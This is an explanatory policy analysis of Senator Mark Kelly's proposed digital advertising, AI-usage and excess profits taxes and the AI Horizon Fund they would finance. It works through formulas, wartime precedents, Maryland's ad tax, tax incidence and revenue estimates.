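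## What are the three taxes, and who would pay them?

A company could owe one of the bill's three taxes without owing the others. Nvidia, for example, makes very large profits but sells chips, not ads.

The rates, size thresholds, exemptions and start dates of Kelly's taxes remain unconfirmed. The bill probably specifies most of them, because Gene Sperling praised its "admirably detailed revenue proposals" in the endorsements that Kelly's office released with it (Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act*, 2026). The table uses letters for the missing numbers, and its formulas are the simplest that fit the reported descriptions.

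| | Digital advertising tax | AI-usage tax | Excess profits tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it falls on | Revenue from digital ads | Data that AI generates | AI firms' profit above normal |
| Rate | *a* (a percentage) | *u* (dollars per 10 kilobytes) | *x* (a percentage) |
| Amount free of tax | *T* | Unconfirmed | *N*, the normal profit |
| Probable formula | *a* × (ad revenue − *T*) | *u* × (bytes generated ÷ 10,000) | *x* × (profit − *N*) |

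A company whose ad revenue is below *T*, or whose profit is below *N*, would owe nothing under that tax.

"Largest" could refer to revenue, stock market value or number of users, and each tax could have its own cutoff. Whichever measure Kelly chose, the bill would need to prevent a company from avoiding the taxes by splitting into subsidiaries that each fall below the cutoff. Tax law usually does this by counting corporations under common ownership together.

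The start dates in the current text may never apply. If the bill lapses in January 2027, Kelly would presumably update them before reintroducing it. Congress usually starts a new business tax at the beginning of a later quarter or tax year, but it can also apply one retroactively. President Truman signed the Korean War excess profits tax in January 1951, and it applied to profits from the previous July onward.

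### Revenue from digital ads

Alphabet, Meta and Amazon sell the most online advertising in the United States, so they would almost certainly pay most of this tax. It would most clearly apply to paid search results, ads in social media feeds and sponsored product listings. Its application to ads in streamed television shows is less clear, because the seller may be a broadcaster that also sells ordinary commercials.

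The bill also has to define whose revenue counts when several companies handle the same ad. Suppose an advertiser pays $1 for an ad on a newspaper's website, and the ad exchange that arranged the sale keeps 30 cents. The tax could apply to the full dollar that passes through the exchange, the 30 cents the exchange keeps, or the 70 cents the newspaper receives for displaying the ad, although few newspapers would be large enough to owe anything. Which definition Kelly used is unconfirmed.

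One way to apply a size threshold is to tax only the receipts above it. A House bill from Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, would tax companies that host digital ads and had at least $2.5 billion in US ad receipts the year before. According to PolicyRisk's *Education Not Endless Scrolling Act*, a tracker's summary of the bill, the tax would take 50 percent of the amount above $2.5 billion. A company with $3.5 billion in receipts would owe $500 million, and a company just over the threshold would owe almost nothing.

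Maryland, which in 2021 became the first state to tax digital advertising, bases each company's rate on its worldwide revenue. The rate ranges from 2.5 percent to 10 percent and applies to all the company's digital ad revenue in Maryland, so moving into a higher bracket raises the tax on every dollar of that revenue. The formula in the table assumes that Kelly's threshold works like Auchincloss's. If it works like Maryland's, *T* drops out of the formula once a company is large enough, and the tax is *a* times its ad revenue.

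A federal tax on American advertising also needs a rule for deciding which sales are American. Congress could use the location of the person who sees the ad or the location of the company that buys it. The choice could greatly change which sales are taxed. Meta reported $18.35 billion of revenue from China in 2024, although the Chinese government blocks Facebook and Instagram. Most of that money came from Chinese businesses advertising to people in other countries, including the United States. Only a tax based on the viewer's location would cover the ads that Americans saw.

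Maryland assigns ad revenue to the state based on where viewers are. A company works out what fraction of the devices that received its ads were in the state, then applies that fraction to its ad revenue. The same method would work nationally, since ad companies already estimate where people are to choose which ads to show them. People who hide their location with a virtual private network would cause some errors, probably small ones.

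### AI use in units of 10 kilobytes

The AI-usage tax appears to equal the number of bytes an AI system produces, divided by 10,000 and multiplied by a fixed price. This formula is an inference from the 10-kilobyte unit of "computational processing" that Leahey (2026) pointed out and Roll Call's description of the tax.

A byte is eight binary digits (0s or 1s), enough to store one letter of ordinary English text. A kilobyte is 1,000 bytes, so ten kilobytes hold about 1,700 words, or about 2,500 tokens at the usual estimate of four letters per token. Some programmers use "kilobyte" to mean 1,024 bytes, which would make each unit 2.4 percent larger and the tax slightly lower.

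Images and video take up far more space than text. The sizes below are typical ones, and real files vary a lot.

| What the AI generates | Approximate size | Taxable units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 300-word answer | 1.8 kilobytes | 0.18 |
| An 80,000-word novel | 480 kilobytes | 48 |
| A detailed image | 1 megabyte | 100 |
| A minute of high-definition video | 37.5 megabytes | 3,750 |

At any price per unit, a minute of video would thus incur as much tax as 78 novels. The tax would also depend on file format, since saving the same image in a more compressed format can shrink it to a fraction of its size. The law or the Treasury would therefore have to say whether to measure the data before or after compression. For text, the tax would depend on the language, because the most common encoding uses one byte for an English letter and three for a Chinese character.

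The word "binary" adds little, since computers store everything in binary form. Programmers sometimes use "binary data" to mean files other than text, such as images and software. On that reading, the tax would exempt most of what chatbots write, and it is hard to believe Kelly intended this.

"Computational processing" is a broader phrase than "generated data", and the difference could be large. A lawyer might upload a 10-megabyte file, which is 1,000 units of data, and ask for a one-paragraph summary, which is about a twentieth of a unit. If Roll Call's description is right, only the summary would count.

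Many models also write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and users may see only a short version of that reasoning or none of it. If a model produced 20 kilobytes of reasoning and a 2-kilobyte answer, its output would count as 2.2 units if the tax covered everything the model generates, but only 0.2 if it covered just what reaches the user. Rounding could also raise the tax. If every answer counted as at least one full unit, a company that mostly generated 2-kilobyte answers would owe five times as much as it would if it added up all its bytes first.

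It is unconfirmed who would do the counting, but it would probably work as it does for federal excise taxes. Companies generally calculate what they owe, report it to the Internal Revenue Service every quarter and keep records the agency can audit. AI companies already count tokens for customers who pay by the token, and could convert those records into bytes. They would need a separate count for products they give away, such as free chatbots and the AI summaries above search results. Nothing in the reported descriptions limits the tax to AI that customers pay for.

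Some progressives had already suggested taxing tokens directly, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026). Companies already have token counts, but each developer divides text into tokens in its own way, so the same sentence can contain a different number of tokens in two models. Counting bytes instead avoids this problem for text in a standard encoding.

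### Developer, cloud host or customer?

Several companies can take part in a single use of AI. For example, an insurer might use Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud service to summarize claims. Anthropic developed the model, Amazon owns the computers, and the insurer asks for the summaries. Congress has to make one of them responsible for the tax, or it could tax the same data two or three times.

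The insurer is the least likely of the three to pay, because Roll Call says the taxes would fall on the largest technology companies. Taxing the developer would put the tax on the company whose product generates the data, but the developer may not have complete records of what happens on another company's computers. The cloud host controls the machines and could measure their output. However, a tax on hosts would apply to a small developer's models when they ran in Amazon's cloud but not when they ran on the developer's own computers.

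Ramzanali names different payers for two kinds of tax that resemble Kelly's. A token tax would fall on AI companies and the businesses that use their products, while a data tax would fall on model makers, online platforms and data brokers. Kelly's tax has features of both, since it charges for AI use but measures that use in data. AI developers are in both groups, so it is a reasonable guess, but not certain, that they would pay Kelly's tax.

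Existing excise taxes offer two models for deciding who owes a tax and who collects it. The federal government collects the gasoline tax when fuel leaves a storage terminal, mostly from the company that owns the fuel at that point, so thousands of gas stations don't have to file returns. Passengers owe the tax on domestic airline tickets, but airlines collect it and send it to the government. An AI tax could follow the airline model by charging businesses that use AI and having their cloud hosts collect the tax. That would reach many companies outside the technology industry, so it would fit poorly with Kelly's description of the bill.

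The tax would also be harder to apply to models that anyone can download. An insurer could run one on its own computers, with no developer or host counting its usage. If the tax applied only to large technology companies, the insurer's use would be untaxed, while the same model might be taxed if Amazon ran it for a customer.

Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California in 2026, had proposed a similar charge of a "fraction of a cent". Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported his campaign's statement that the charge would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers", but the campaign did not specify the fraction. Kelly's bill is more specific because it defines the unit. It is unconfirmed whether the bill exempts data generated for consumers, schools, hospitals or government agencies.

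### Profit above a normal level

To apply the excess profits tax, the government would have to decide which companies are AI firms, how to measure their profits and how much of those profits is normal. Model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would fit almost any definition of an AI firm. Nvidia would count if the definition included AI chip sellers, and Microsoft or Amazon would count if it included cloud services. A bank that used AI to cut its costs would probably not count, since the bill targets technology companies.

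The definition of "AI firm" greatly affects who pays. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, are unprofitable, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. If the term covered only companies whose main business is developing models, the tax might initially raise nothing. If it included the five profitable companies, the bill would have to specify whether all their profits counted. Alphabet, for instance, uses AI throughout its search business, so separating its AI profits from the rest would depend heavily on accounting choices.

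Profit can mean the figure a company reports to shareholders or the figure on its tax return, and the two usually differ. Tax law lets companies deduct much of the cost of new equipment immediately, while their reports to shareholders spread that cost over several years. A company that is building data centers quickly can therefore report large profits to shareholders and much smaller ones on its tax return. Ramzanali cites effective federal income tax rates of 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, against a standard rate of 21 percent. Deductions explain only part of the difference, but the figures suggest that an excess profits tax based on tax returns could raise far less than one based on shareholder reports. Congress used the shareholder figure for the 15 percent minimum tax on very large corporations that it passed in 2022.

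Congress taxed excess profits during both world wars and the Korean War. It defined normal profit either as a fixed return on the money invested in a company or as roughly what the company had earned before the war.

The Revenue Act of 1918 based a company's normal profit on its invested capital, which was roughly the money shareholders had put in plus the profits the company had kept. A company could earn 8 percent of that capital, plus $3,000, before it owed any excess profits tax. A company with $10 million of invested capital had a normal profit of $803,000. Congress ended the tax after 1921.

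In 1940 Congress let companies define their normal profit as either 8 percent of their invested capital or 95 percent of their average profit from 1936 through 1939. A company that had prospered in the late 1930s would normally choose the profit average, while one that had struggled would choose the return on capital. The top rate reached 95 percent before Congress ended the tax at the close of 1945.

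The Korean War tax also gave companies a choice of methods. The earnings method initially exempted profits up to 85 percent of a company's average in its best three years from 1946 through 1949. Past profits are a poor guide to what a new or fast-growing business would normally earn, so Congress wrote special rules for such companies, and some new ones could use the typical rate of return in their industry. The excess profits tax was 30 percent, on top of the ordinary corporate income tax, and it expired at the end of 1953.

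Despite its name, the 1980 "windfall profit tax" on oil was an excise tax. It applied to the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price set by law. It offers little help in defining a normal profit for an AI company, which has no single product like a barrel of oil.

Kelly's method for calculating normal profit is unconfirmed, and each of the old methods would treat AI companies differently. If normal profit were based on earnings before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, most of Nvidia's recent profit would count as excess. OpenAI has no profitable years to use as a base, so all of its profit would be excess unless the bill had a rule for new companies. Basing normal profit on a return on capital would favor companies with expensive data centers, because each extra $1 billion of capital would raise normal profit by $80 million at the old 8 percent rate. Congress would then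 need to decide whether to count borrowed money as capital. In World War II, it counted half.

### An invented company

Saguaro, an invented company, sells ads on its search engine and lets people use its AI models. It is large enough to owe all three taxes. In one year it has:

- $40 billion of digital advertising revenue in the United States
- 10 petabytes of AI-generated data, which is 10 quadrillion bytes
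- $30 billion of profit, all of which the law treats as an AI firm's profit
- $150 billion of invested capital
- an average profit of $16 billion in the earlier years that the law uses for comparison

**Digital advertising tax.** Saguaro owes *a* × ($40 billion − *T*). With no threshold, each percentage point of the rate adds $400 million to its tax. With a $2.5 billion threshold, as in Auchincloss's bill, each point adds $375 million, and his 50 percent rate would make the tax $18.75 billion. Maryland's top rate of 10 percent, applied to all $40 billion, would make it $4 billion. Neither rate comes from Kelly's bill.

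**AI-usage tax.** Ten quadrillion bytes divided by 10,000 is 1 trillion units, so Saguaro owes *u* × 1 trillion. If *u* were one hundredth of a cent, the tax would be $100 million. At a full cent, it would be $10 billion. Suppose Saguaro charges business customers $10 per million tokens of text. A unit of about 2,500 tokens then sells for 2.5 cents. If Saguaro passed on the whole tax, a customer's bill would rise by 0.4 percent at the lower rate and 40 percent at the higher one.

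**Excess profits tax.** Saguaro owes *x* × ($30 billion − *N*). The three wartime laws would give it these amounts of normal and excess profit, assuming that it always chose the option with the larger normal profit:

| Law | Normal profit (*N*) | Excess profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1918: 8 percent of invested capital | $12 billion | $18 billion |
| 1940: 95 percent of past profit | $15.2 billion | $14.8 billion |
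| Korean War: 85 percent of past profit | $13.6 billion | $16.4 billion |

Each percentage point of the rate would therefore cost Saguaro between $148 million and $180 million. Under the Korean War law's 30 percent rate and definition of normal profit, Saguaro would owe $4.92 billion.

With all amounts in billions of dollars, except *u*, which stays in dollars, Saguaro's total is:

*a* × (40 − *T*) + 1,000 × *u* + *x* × (30 − *N*)

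This total is correct only if Saguaro cannot deduct the advertising and usage taxes from the profit subject to the excess profits tax. Businesses can usually deduct excise taxes, although Congress sometimes forbids it, as it did with the 2022 tax on stock buybacks. If Saguaro paid $2 billion in the two taxes and could deduct them, its profit would fall to $28 billion and its excess profit under the 1918 method would fall from $18 billion to $16 billion. At a 30 percent rate, the deduction would save it $600 million in excess profits tax.

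## Would the taxes raise enough money, and from the right companies?

The taxes could raise tens of billions of dollars a year, but much of the money would probably come from advertising and from Nvidia's chip profits. OpenAI would owe little or no excess profits tax while it is losing money, and its customers could bear much of its AI-usage tax. All of this depends on tax rates that are still unconfirmed. Kelly's office gave Roll Call no revenue estimate, and no official estimate appears to have been published since.

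### What kilobytes measure

In a post about his October commentary for Bloomberg Tax, *Kelly's AI tax bill struggles to link tech with economic harms*, Leahey wrote that the bill "makes some odd choices" and cited the 10-kilobyte unit as his example. The unit is a poor measure of how much AI someone uses and an even worse measure of harm to workers.

The table shows how a hypothetical tax of one hundredth of a cent per unit would affect three AI products. In this example, text costs $10 per million tokens and a 10-second video costs $1.

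| What the customer gets | Price | Taxable units | Tax | Tax as a share of price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A 500-word page | 0.75 cents | 0.3 | 0.003 cents | 0.4% |
| A 10-second high-definition video | $1 | 625 | 6.25 cents | 6.25% |
| A 50-word answer after a million tokens of reasoning, counting only the answer | $10 | 0.03 | 0.0003 cents | 0.00003% |
| The same answer, counting the reasoning | $10 | 400 | 4 cents | 0.4% |

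If the tax counts only the answer and not the reasoning behind it, the tax on the page of text is ten times the tax on the short answer, even though the customer paid about 1,300 times as much for the short answer as for the page. Counting the reasoning would fix that, because the tax would then be the same share of the price for all English text. The share for video would still be about 16 times higher.

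Suppose an AI system takes over the written work of a customer service agent who answers 50 people a day with about 300 words each. That is 90 kilobytes, or 9 units, a day, and 2,250 units in a working year of 250 days. Even at a full cent per unit, the tax on a year of this work would be $22.50, while the typical American customer service agent earns a little over $40,000. Counting ten times as much hidden reasoning as visible text would raise the tax to about $250. No employer would keep the agent to avoid that. A single minute of high-definition video is 3,750 units, so the government would collect more from one person making short films than from a company that had eliminated a job.

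So Leahey's title is fair if the purpose of the tax is to make companies pay for the jobs they eliminate. Some of the bill's supporters describe it that way. In an endorsement that Kelly published, Al Sharpton said that companies profiting from AI "have an obligation to the workers that technology displaces".

But a tax can pay for a program without measuring the problem the program addresses. The gasoline tax pays for roads, and Congress taxes gallons because they are easy to count, though they are only a rough measure of the wear a vehicle causes. Similarly, Kelly's "fair share" argument is that companies making a lot of money from AI should contribute, whether or not a particular chatbot replaced any workers.

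The more accurate measures would also be much harder to use. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for conservative state legislators, wants states to stop singling out AI for taxation. Its model bill, *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, defines computing power by factors that include processing speed, memory, data throughput and energy consumption. A tax based on that definition would need a formula for combining these factors, and companies would fight over how much each one counts. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, told Bloomberg Tax in May that even tokens and robots are hard to define. A tax on AI layoffs would be harder still to use, because it would depend on employers admitting that AI was the reason.

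Price is a better simple measure than bytes for AI that customers pay for. A 1 percent tax on the products in the table would be 0.0075 cents on the page, 1 cent on the video and 10 cents on the hard question, regardless of the video's file size or whether the reasoning counted. Free chatbots and AI summaries above search results have no price to tax, but a byte count works for them. Congress could tax the price where there is one and bytes elsewhere.

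Leahey's point about harm also applies to the digital advertising tax. AI tools that write and place ads replace some marketing work, but a company would also owe the tax on ads that people wrote. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes several harms that AI can impose on others, including environmental pressure on local communities, the displacement of workers and artists, and systemic risks from rapid development. A single charge per kilobyte could not vary with all of these, and Kelly would spend the revenue on addressing only some of them.

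### Who would bear the cost?

Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, said in his endorsement that the bill "is paid for by the industry, so the cost doesn't fall on workers alone". Technology companies would pay the taxes, but who bears the cost, which economists call tax incidence, depends on how they respond. A company can raise its prices, pay its staff or suppliers less, or accept a lower profit. Hebous and Klemm (2026) make the general point in *Can Siri and Alexa Pay Taxes?* that people ultimately bear the burden of a tax on AI.

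Advertisers have reason to expect higher bills. In November 2020 Google began adding 2 percent to the price of ads shown in Britain and 5 percent to the price of ads shown in Austria, after both countries taxed large digital companies. In an opinion piece excerpted in Briefly's *Small businesses are paying the price for Washington's digital ad tax*, an advertiser in Washington state wrote that Google, Meta and Amazon "simply updated their billing software" and added the whole tax to every invoice. But Washington's law extended the state sales tax to advertising, and sellers normally add sales tax to the bill, so the Washington case is weaker evidence about Kelly's proposed tax on the platforms' own revenue.

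Advertisers also may not be worse off when a surcharge appears on their invoices, because platforms sell many ads by auction and advertisers can lower their bids. Suppose a florist will pay up to $1 for each person who clicks on her ad. If the platform adds a 10 percent surcharge, she can lower her bid to 91 cents, which keeps her total at about $1. If every bidder does the same and the platform has the same number of ads to sell, the platform receives 91 cents instead of $1. The platform then bears the surcharge, even though it appears on the florist's bill.

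In real auctions, though, platforms set minimum prices, some advertisers never adjust their bids, and many lack good alternatives. A company selling online can't easily replace Google ads with a billboard. Advertisers would therefore bear some of the tax, as would shoppers through higher prices. Platforms would probably bear a larger share than their invoices suggested, especially after the first few months.

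The AI-usage tax would be easier to pass on, because every extra kilobyte would add to a developer's costs. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, an August 2026 article for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel argue that a tax on tokens would fall on productive and wasteful uses alike. If an insurer uses AI to process claims, part of the tax could reach people through their premiums. The same reasoning applies to a tax on bytes.

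Competition would limit how much of the tax developers could pass on to customers. If the tax covers only the largest companies, a smaller rival could keep its old price, and a customer could run a downloadable model on its own computers. The taxed companies would then have to absorb more of the cost or lose business. Customers would benefit, but the AI Horizon Fund would receive nothing from the business that left. Developers can't raise the price of a free chatbot in the same way, so they would be more likely to shorten its answers, tighten limits on its use or show more ads.

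A well-designed excess profits tax is the hardest of the three to pass on. If a company has already set its prices to maximize profit, it gains nothing by raising them when the government takes a share of that profit. Shareholders would bear most of the cost, including people whose pension funds own technology stocks. So Goldman's claim is most accurate for the excess profits tax and least accurate for the AI-usage tax.

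### Maryland's advertising tax

Maryland has had a tax like Kelly's proposed advertising tax longer than any other state. The legislature passed it in 2020 to help pay for schools, Governor Larry Hogan vetoed it, and the legislature overrode his veto in February 2021. The first payments were due in 2022.

Maryland lawmakers anticipated the surcharges and banned companies from passing on the tax through a separate fee or line on the bill, although companies could still raise their prices. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the ban violated the First Amendment because it restricted what companies could tell customers about the tax. Congress would face the same problem if it tried to stop Google from printing "AI Horizon Fund surcharge" on its invoices.

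Opponents also challenged the tax itself in court. In March 2022 a federal judge dismissed most of their case because federal law generally keeps federal courts from blocking state taxes. The Tax Foundation's *Maryland Digital Advertising Tax Litigation Focus Moves to State Courts* (2022) called such taxes "legally dubious in the extreme" and said lawmakers struggled to give a rationale for Maryland's. A state judge struck the tax down in October 2022, but Maryland's highest court threw out that ruling in May 2023 because the companies should first have gone through the state's tax appeals process. Several large companies then sought refunds through that process, but the outcome of their claims is unconfirmed.

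Most of these legal arguments would not help a company challenge Kelly's tax. The state judge relied partly on the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which restricts state and local taxes on online commerce, and on constitutional limits on states' power to burden interstate trade. Neither applies to Congress. A First Amendment challenge is more plausible. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink, partly because an exemption meant that only a few large newspapers paid it. A tax on only the largest sellers of digital ads is similar, although Google and Amazon are not newspapers and much of what they sell has little to do with publishing.

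The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a left-leaning research group, argues that taxing ads is a way of taxing consumption. People pay for search engines and social media by looking at ads, so an ordinary sales tax misses these services. This is a decent argument for an advertising tax, but it doesn't depend on AI.

State analysts expected Maryland's tax to raise as much as $250 million a year, but it has raised far less. By June 2025 it had raised "over $170 million" in total, according to *Fiedler, Abney, Inglis propose taxation of digital advertisements sold by mega-corporations*, a press release from Pennsylvania House Democrats for a similar tax in their own state. If that total was up to date, Maryland was collecting a little over $50 million a year, about a fifth of the analysts' highest estimate.

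### What one percentage point might raise

A chart in ITEP's *Taxing Advertising Would Modernize State Sales Tax Bases for the Information Age* shows digital advertising growing from 0.56 percent of GDP in 2017 to a projected 1.52 percent in 2030. A straight line between those points gives about 1.2 percent in 2026. With GDP of about $32 trillion, the national digital advertising market would be roughly $384 billion.

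The next unknown is how much of this revenue goes to companies large enough to owe the tax. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that the tax applies from the first dollar.

| Share of the market that is taxable | Taxable revenue | Yield of each percentage point | Yield at 10 percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $192 billion | $1.9 billion | $19 billion |
| 65% | $250 billion | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |
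| 80% | $307 billion | $3.1 billion | $31 billion |

Auchincloss's bill would exempt the first $2.5 billion of each company's ad revenue, which makes little difference to the amount raised. If three companies paid the tax, the exemption would remove $7.5 billion from the tax base and reduce revenue by $75 million for each percentage point of the tax rate.

In the middle case, a tax of 1.2 percent would bring in $3 billion a year, enough to repay the Treasury's $30 billion over a decade without interest. The rate would have to be higher to cover anything the AI Horizon Fund spent on workers, and the unemployment benefits could be a large and unpredictable part of that spending.

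Maryland's record suggests that these estimates may be much too high. The state has about 1.8 percent of the country's population, so the same revenue per person nationally would be just under $3 billion a year. The table's estimate for a 10 percent tax is $19 billion to $31 billion, and 10 percent is Maryland's top rate, which the largest platforms should owe. The Pennsylvania figure may have been out of date, and companies may have attributed less advertising to Maryland than its population would suggest. Even so, the gap is large enough to treat the table's estimates as an upper range.

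The government as a whole would also gain less than the fund received. A company that pays an advertising tax has less taxable profit or less money to pay in wages. Congress's official estimators usually assume that this reduces other federal revenue by roughly a quarter of what an excise tax collects. In the middle case, the fund would receive $2.5 billion for each percentage point of tax, but the government would gain only about $1.9 billion overall.

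Advertising revenue can also fall in a recession, when the fund's costs are rising. American companies spent about 3 percent less on internet advertising in 2009, even though the industry was young and otherwise growing fast. Online ads now make up most of the advertising market, so they have less room to take revenue from television and newspapers during the next recession. The Tax Foundation makes a similar objection to an AI excise tax, warning that excise revenue tends to be small and volatile.

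The yield of the AI-usage tax is even harder to estimate. In October 2025 Google said that it was processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month. At four bytes per token, that is 520 billion units a month. A tax of one hundredth of a cent per unit would raise about $620 million a year from Google, and a full cent would raise $62 billion, so a revenue estimate that doesn't specify the rate is close to meaningless. The token count covers the whole world and includes text that users put in, so it overstates what the United States could tax. But it is also more than a year old, and counting bytes would add a great deal for video.

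### Nvidia's profits and OpenAI's losses

OpenAI's third-quarter results fit Ramzanali's description of the leading AI developers as unprofitable. Its revenue was $10 billion, almost triple that of a year earlier, but it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Anthropic's profit or loss for the quarter is unconfirmed.

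OpenAI might owe nothing under Kelly's tax for years after it becomes profitable. Under the ordinary corporate income tax, a company can use past losses to offset up to 80 percent of its taxable income in a later year. If Kelly's tax had a similar rule, several years of large losses would shelter a lot of OpenAI's future profit. Without such a rule, OpenAI could owe tax on "excess" profits before it had earned back what its investors put in, which would be hard to defend.

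Nvidia is in the opposite position. It made a net profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would total $261 billion. Nvidia averaged about $6 billion a year in profit over the three financial years ending in January 2023, mostly before the AI boom. If Congress used that average as normal profit, about $255 billion would count as excess, and each percentage point of the tax would raise about $2.6 billion from Nvidia.

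The method for calculating normal profit would make little difference to Nvidia's tax. Suppose Congress instead exempted an 8 percent return on capital and Nvidia had $300 billion of capital, a generous assumption. Its normal profit would be $24 billion, and each percentage point of tax would still raise about $2.4 billion a year. At the Korean War rate of 30 percent, Nvidia would owe more than $70 billion a year, over twice the fund's starting money.

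Whether a chipmaker counts as an "AI firm" could therefore matter more to the fund than any detail of the advertising tax. Including Nvidia would fit Kelly's first argument for the taxes, since few companies have gained more from AI, but it would be odd under his second, because Nvidia sells the chips and other companies decide which jobs to cut.

Nvidia is also a risky source of money for a fund. Its profits depend on how much cloud companies and AI developers spend on chips, and some of that money comes from investors who are covering the developers' losses. If those investors stopped, Nvidia's profits would fall quickly, possibly at the same time as layoffs spread through the technology industry.

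Another problem is that a large platform's profits can include gains on investments it has not sold. Amazon's profit for the third quarter of 2025 included a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion from an increase in the value of its stake in Anthropic. Depending on how Kelly's bill defines profit, Amazon could owe tax because investors valued Anthropic more highly, while Anthropic owed nothing.

### When should Congress tax AI, and how?

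Korinek and Lockwood (2026) point out in *The future of tax policy* that taxes on labor provide about three-quarters of federal revenue, so a large shift from human work to AI would leave the government with less money even if the economy grew. Kelly's bill does not address this problem. Korinek and Lockwood conclude that most taxation will have to move away from labor, but they would not start by taxing the machines.

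Korinek and Lockwood distinguish AI that people consume from AI that companies use to produce something else. Paying for a chatbot to plan a vacation is consumption, and taxing it does little damage to production. But if a drug company uses the same model to design molecules, a tax makes research more expensive and can build up as each business adds it to its prices. They compare taxing computing power now to taxing steel during the Industrial Revolution.

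By that standard, Kelly's AI-usage tax would be a poor choice unless it exempted business use. That exemption would be awkward in a bill about workers, because businesses are replacing them. Steyer's California proposal instead charged large corporate users, not consumers.

Their reasoning is more favorable to the excess profits tax. *Korinek & Lockwood — Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a summary of their work, gives the main principle as sparing the normal return on capital while heavily taxing "rents". Rents are profits beyond those needed to make an investment worthwhile, and they often come from owning something others can't copy, such as a unique dataset. Hebous and Klemm also prefer taxing the rents of the digital economy to taxing AI itself. But it is hard to tell a rent from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. Investors in AI developers accept years of losses for a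 chance at a very large profit, and a tax that takes much of the profit without sharing the losses would discourage some of them.

Korinek and Lockwood argue that the right tax also depends on how far AI has advanced. Taxing AI systems directly could make sense if the systems grew autonomous enough to accumulate resources for their own use. Their working paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), treats this as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to catch each year. A high tax gives people more now but leaves less to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people value the future compared with the present. Korinek has disclosed an unpaid role with Anthropic, which is relevant to his advice against taxing AI developers' main input, though the argument against taxing inputs is much older than the AI industry.

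Another way to handle timing is to raise the tax rate as unemployment rises, which a House bill to tax tokens would do, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). This would keep the tax low if the feared job losses never came, but it could also raise costs for businesses during a recession unrelated to AI.

Gordon and Patel doubt that Congress should single out AI. They point out that a tax high enough to reduce AI use sharply would also shrink its own revenue. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants both to slow AI and to raise a lot of money, but it matters less for Kelly, whose bill needs the money and could use a low rate. Gordon and Patel think a windfall profits tax would avoid discouraging AI use, but they warn that the profits are hard to capture and that real revenue may be years away, a warning that fits OpenAI much better than Nvidia.

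They would prefer that Congress tax capital income more effectively, for example by raising corporate or capital gains tax rates. Part of their case is about the national debt, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to rise from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent by 2056. In the scenarios they cite, AI would lower the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points, but the debt would still grow. Kelly has not proposed his taxes as a way to fix the debt, so this is a better argument about priorities than about his bill. Patel and Aparna Mathur's *Taxing artificial intelligence* (Brookings, October 2026) surveys the wider range of AI taxes.

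Other experts have also been wary of special treatment for AI. In *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals*, Leddy found that analysts across the political spectrum repeatedly raised neutrality, the idea that the tax code should neither favor nor punish a particular technology. Neutrality could still allow higher taxes on technology companies, because the current code already helps them. Ramzanali cites $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025 for Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft and Alphabet received the most, more than $18 billion each, and Nvidia received the least, at $6.8 billion.

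Cutting those breaks by a fifth would raise $15 billion a year at first, the same amount as six percentage points of the advertising tax would raise in the middle case above. The government would not have to define an AI firm or count kilobytes. The gain would shrink later because some of the breaks only let companies deduct equipment costs sooner. A company that lost an early deduction could still take it in a later year.

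## How would the AI Horizon Fund be run, and what training and jobs would it pay for?

The AI Horizon Fund would start with $30 billion, about ten times what Congress gives states each year under the main federal job-training law. How the bill would divide the money among its programs is unconfirmed, as are the size of the grants and most of the conditions for getting one. In earlier programs, training for particular jobs that employers wanted to fill sometimes raised pay a lot, while general retraining had mixed results. The paid service jobs are the most promising part of the plan for beginners, but only if they lead to permanent jobs.

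### How money would enter and leave the fund

The main training law is the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, which pays for public job centers and for courses that job seekers choose. Congress provided about $2.9 billion for its grants to states in fiscal year 2024.

Roll Call reported where the fund's money would come from and that the fund would repay the Treasury. If the rest works as it does for other federal trust funds, the money would move in five steps:

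1. Congress appropriates $30 billion, and the Treasury credits it to the fund.
2. Companies pay the three taxes to the Internal Revenue Service, and the Treasury credits the fund with the same amount.
3. The Treasury invests whatever the fund does not yet need in government bonds.
4. The fund pays back the $30 billion in installments.
5. Federal agencies award grants to states, colleges, unions or nonprofits, and states pay the higher unemployment benefits.

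The repayment period and interest rate are unconfirmed. At 4 percent over ten years, the fund would owe the Treasury about $3.7 billion a year. If the taxes raised $5 billion a year, only $1.3 billion would be left for workers. Repaying over 30 years would cut the annual payment to about $1.7 billion and leave $3.3 billion for workers, but the fund would pay far more interest in total.

Whether the bill keeps the roadmap's mandatory spending is unconfirmed. If it does, an agency could promise a community college three years of money, and the college could hire instructors. If Congress had to approve the spending each year, the college might offer a few short courses and wait to see whether more money came. The bill could also fall between the two. For example, fines from federal criminals go automatically into the Crime Victims Fund, but Congress limits how much the fund can pay out each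 year.

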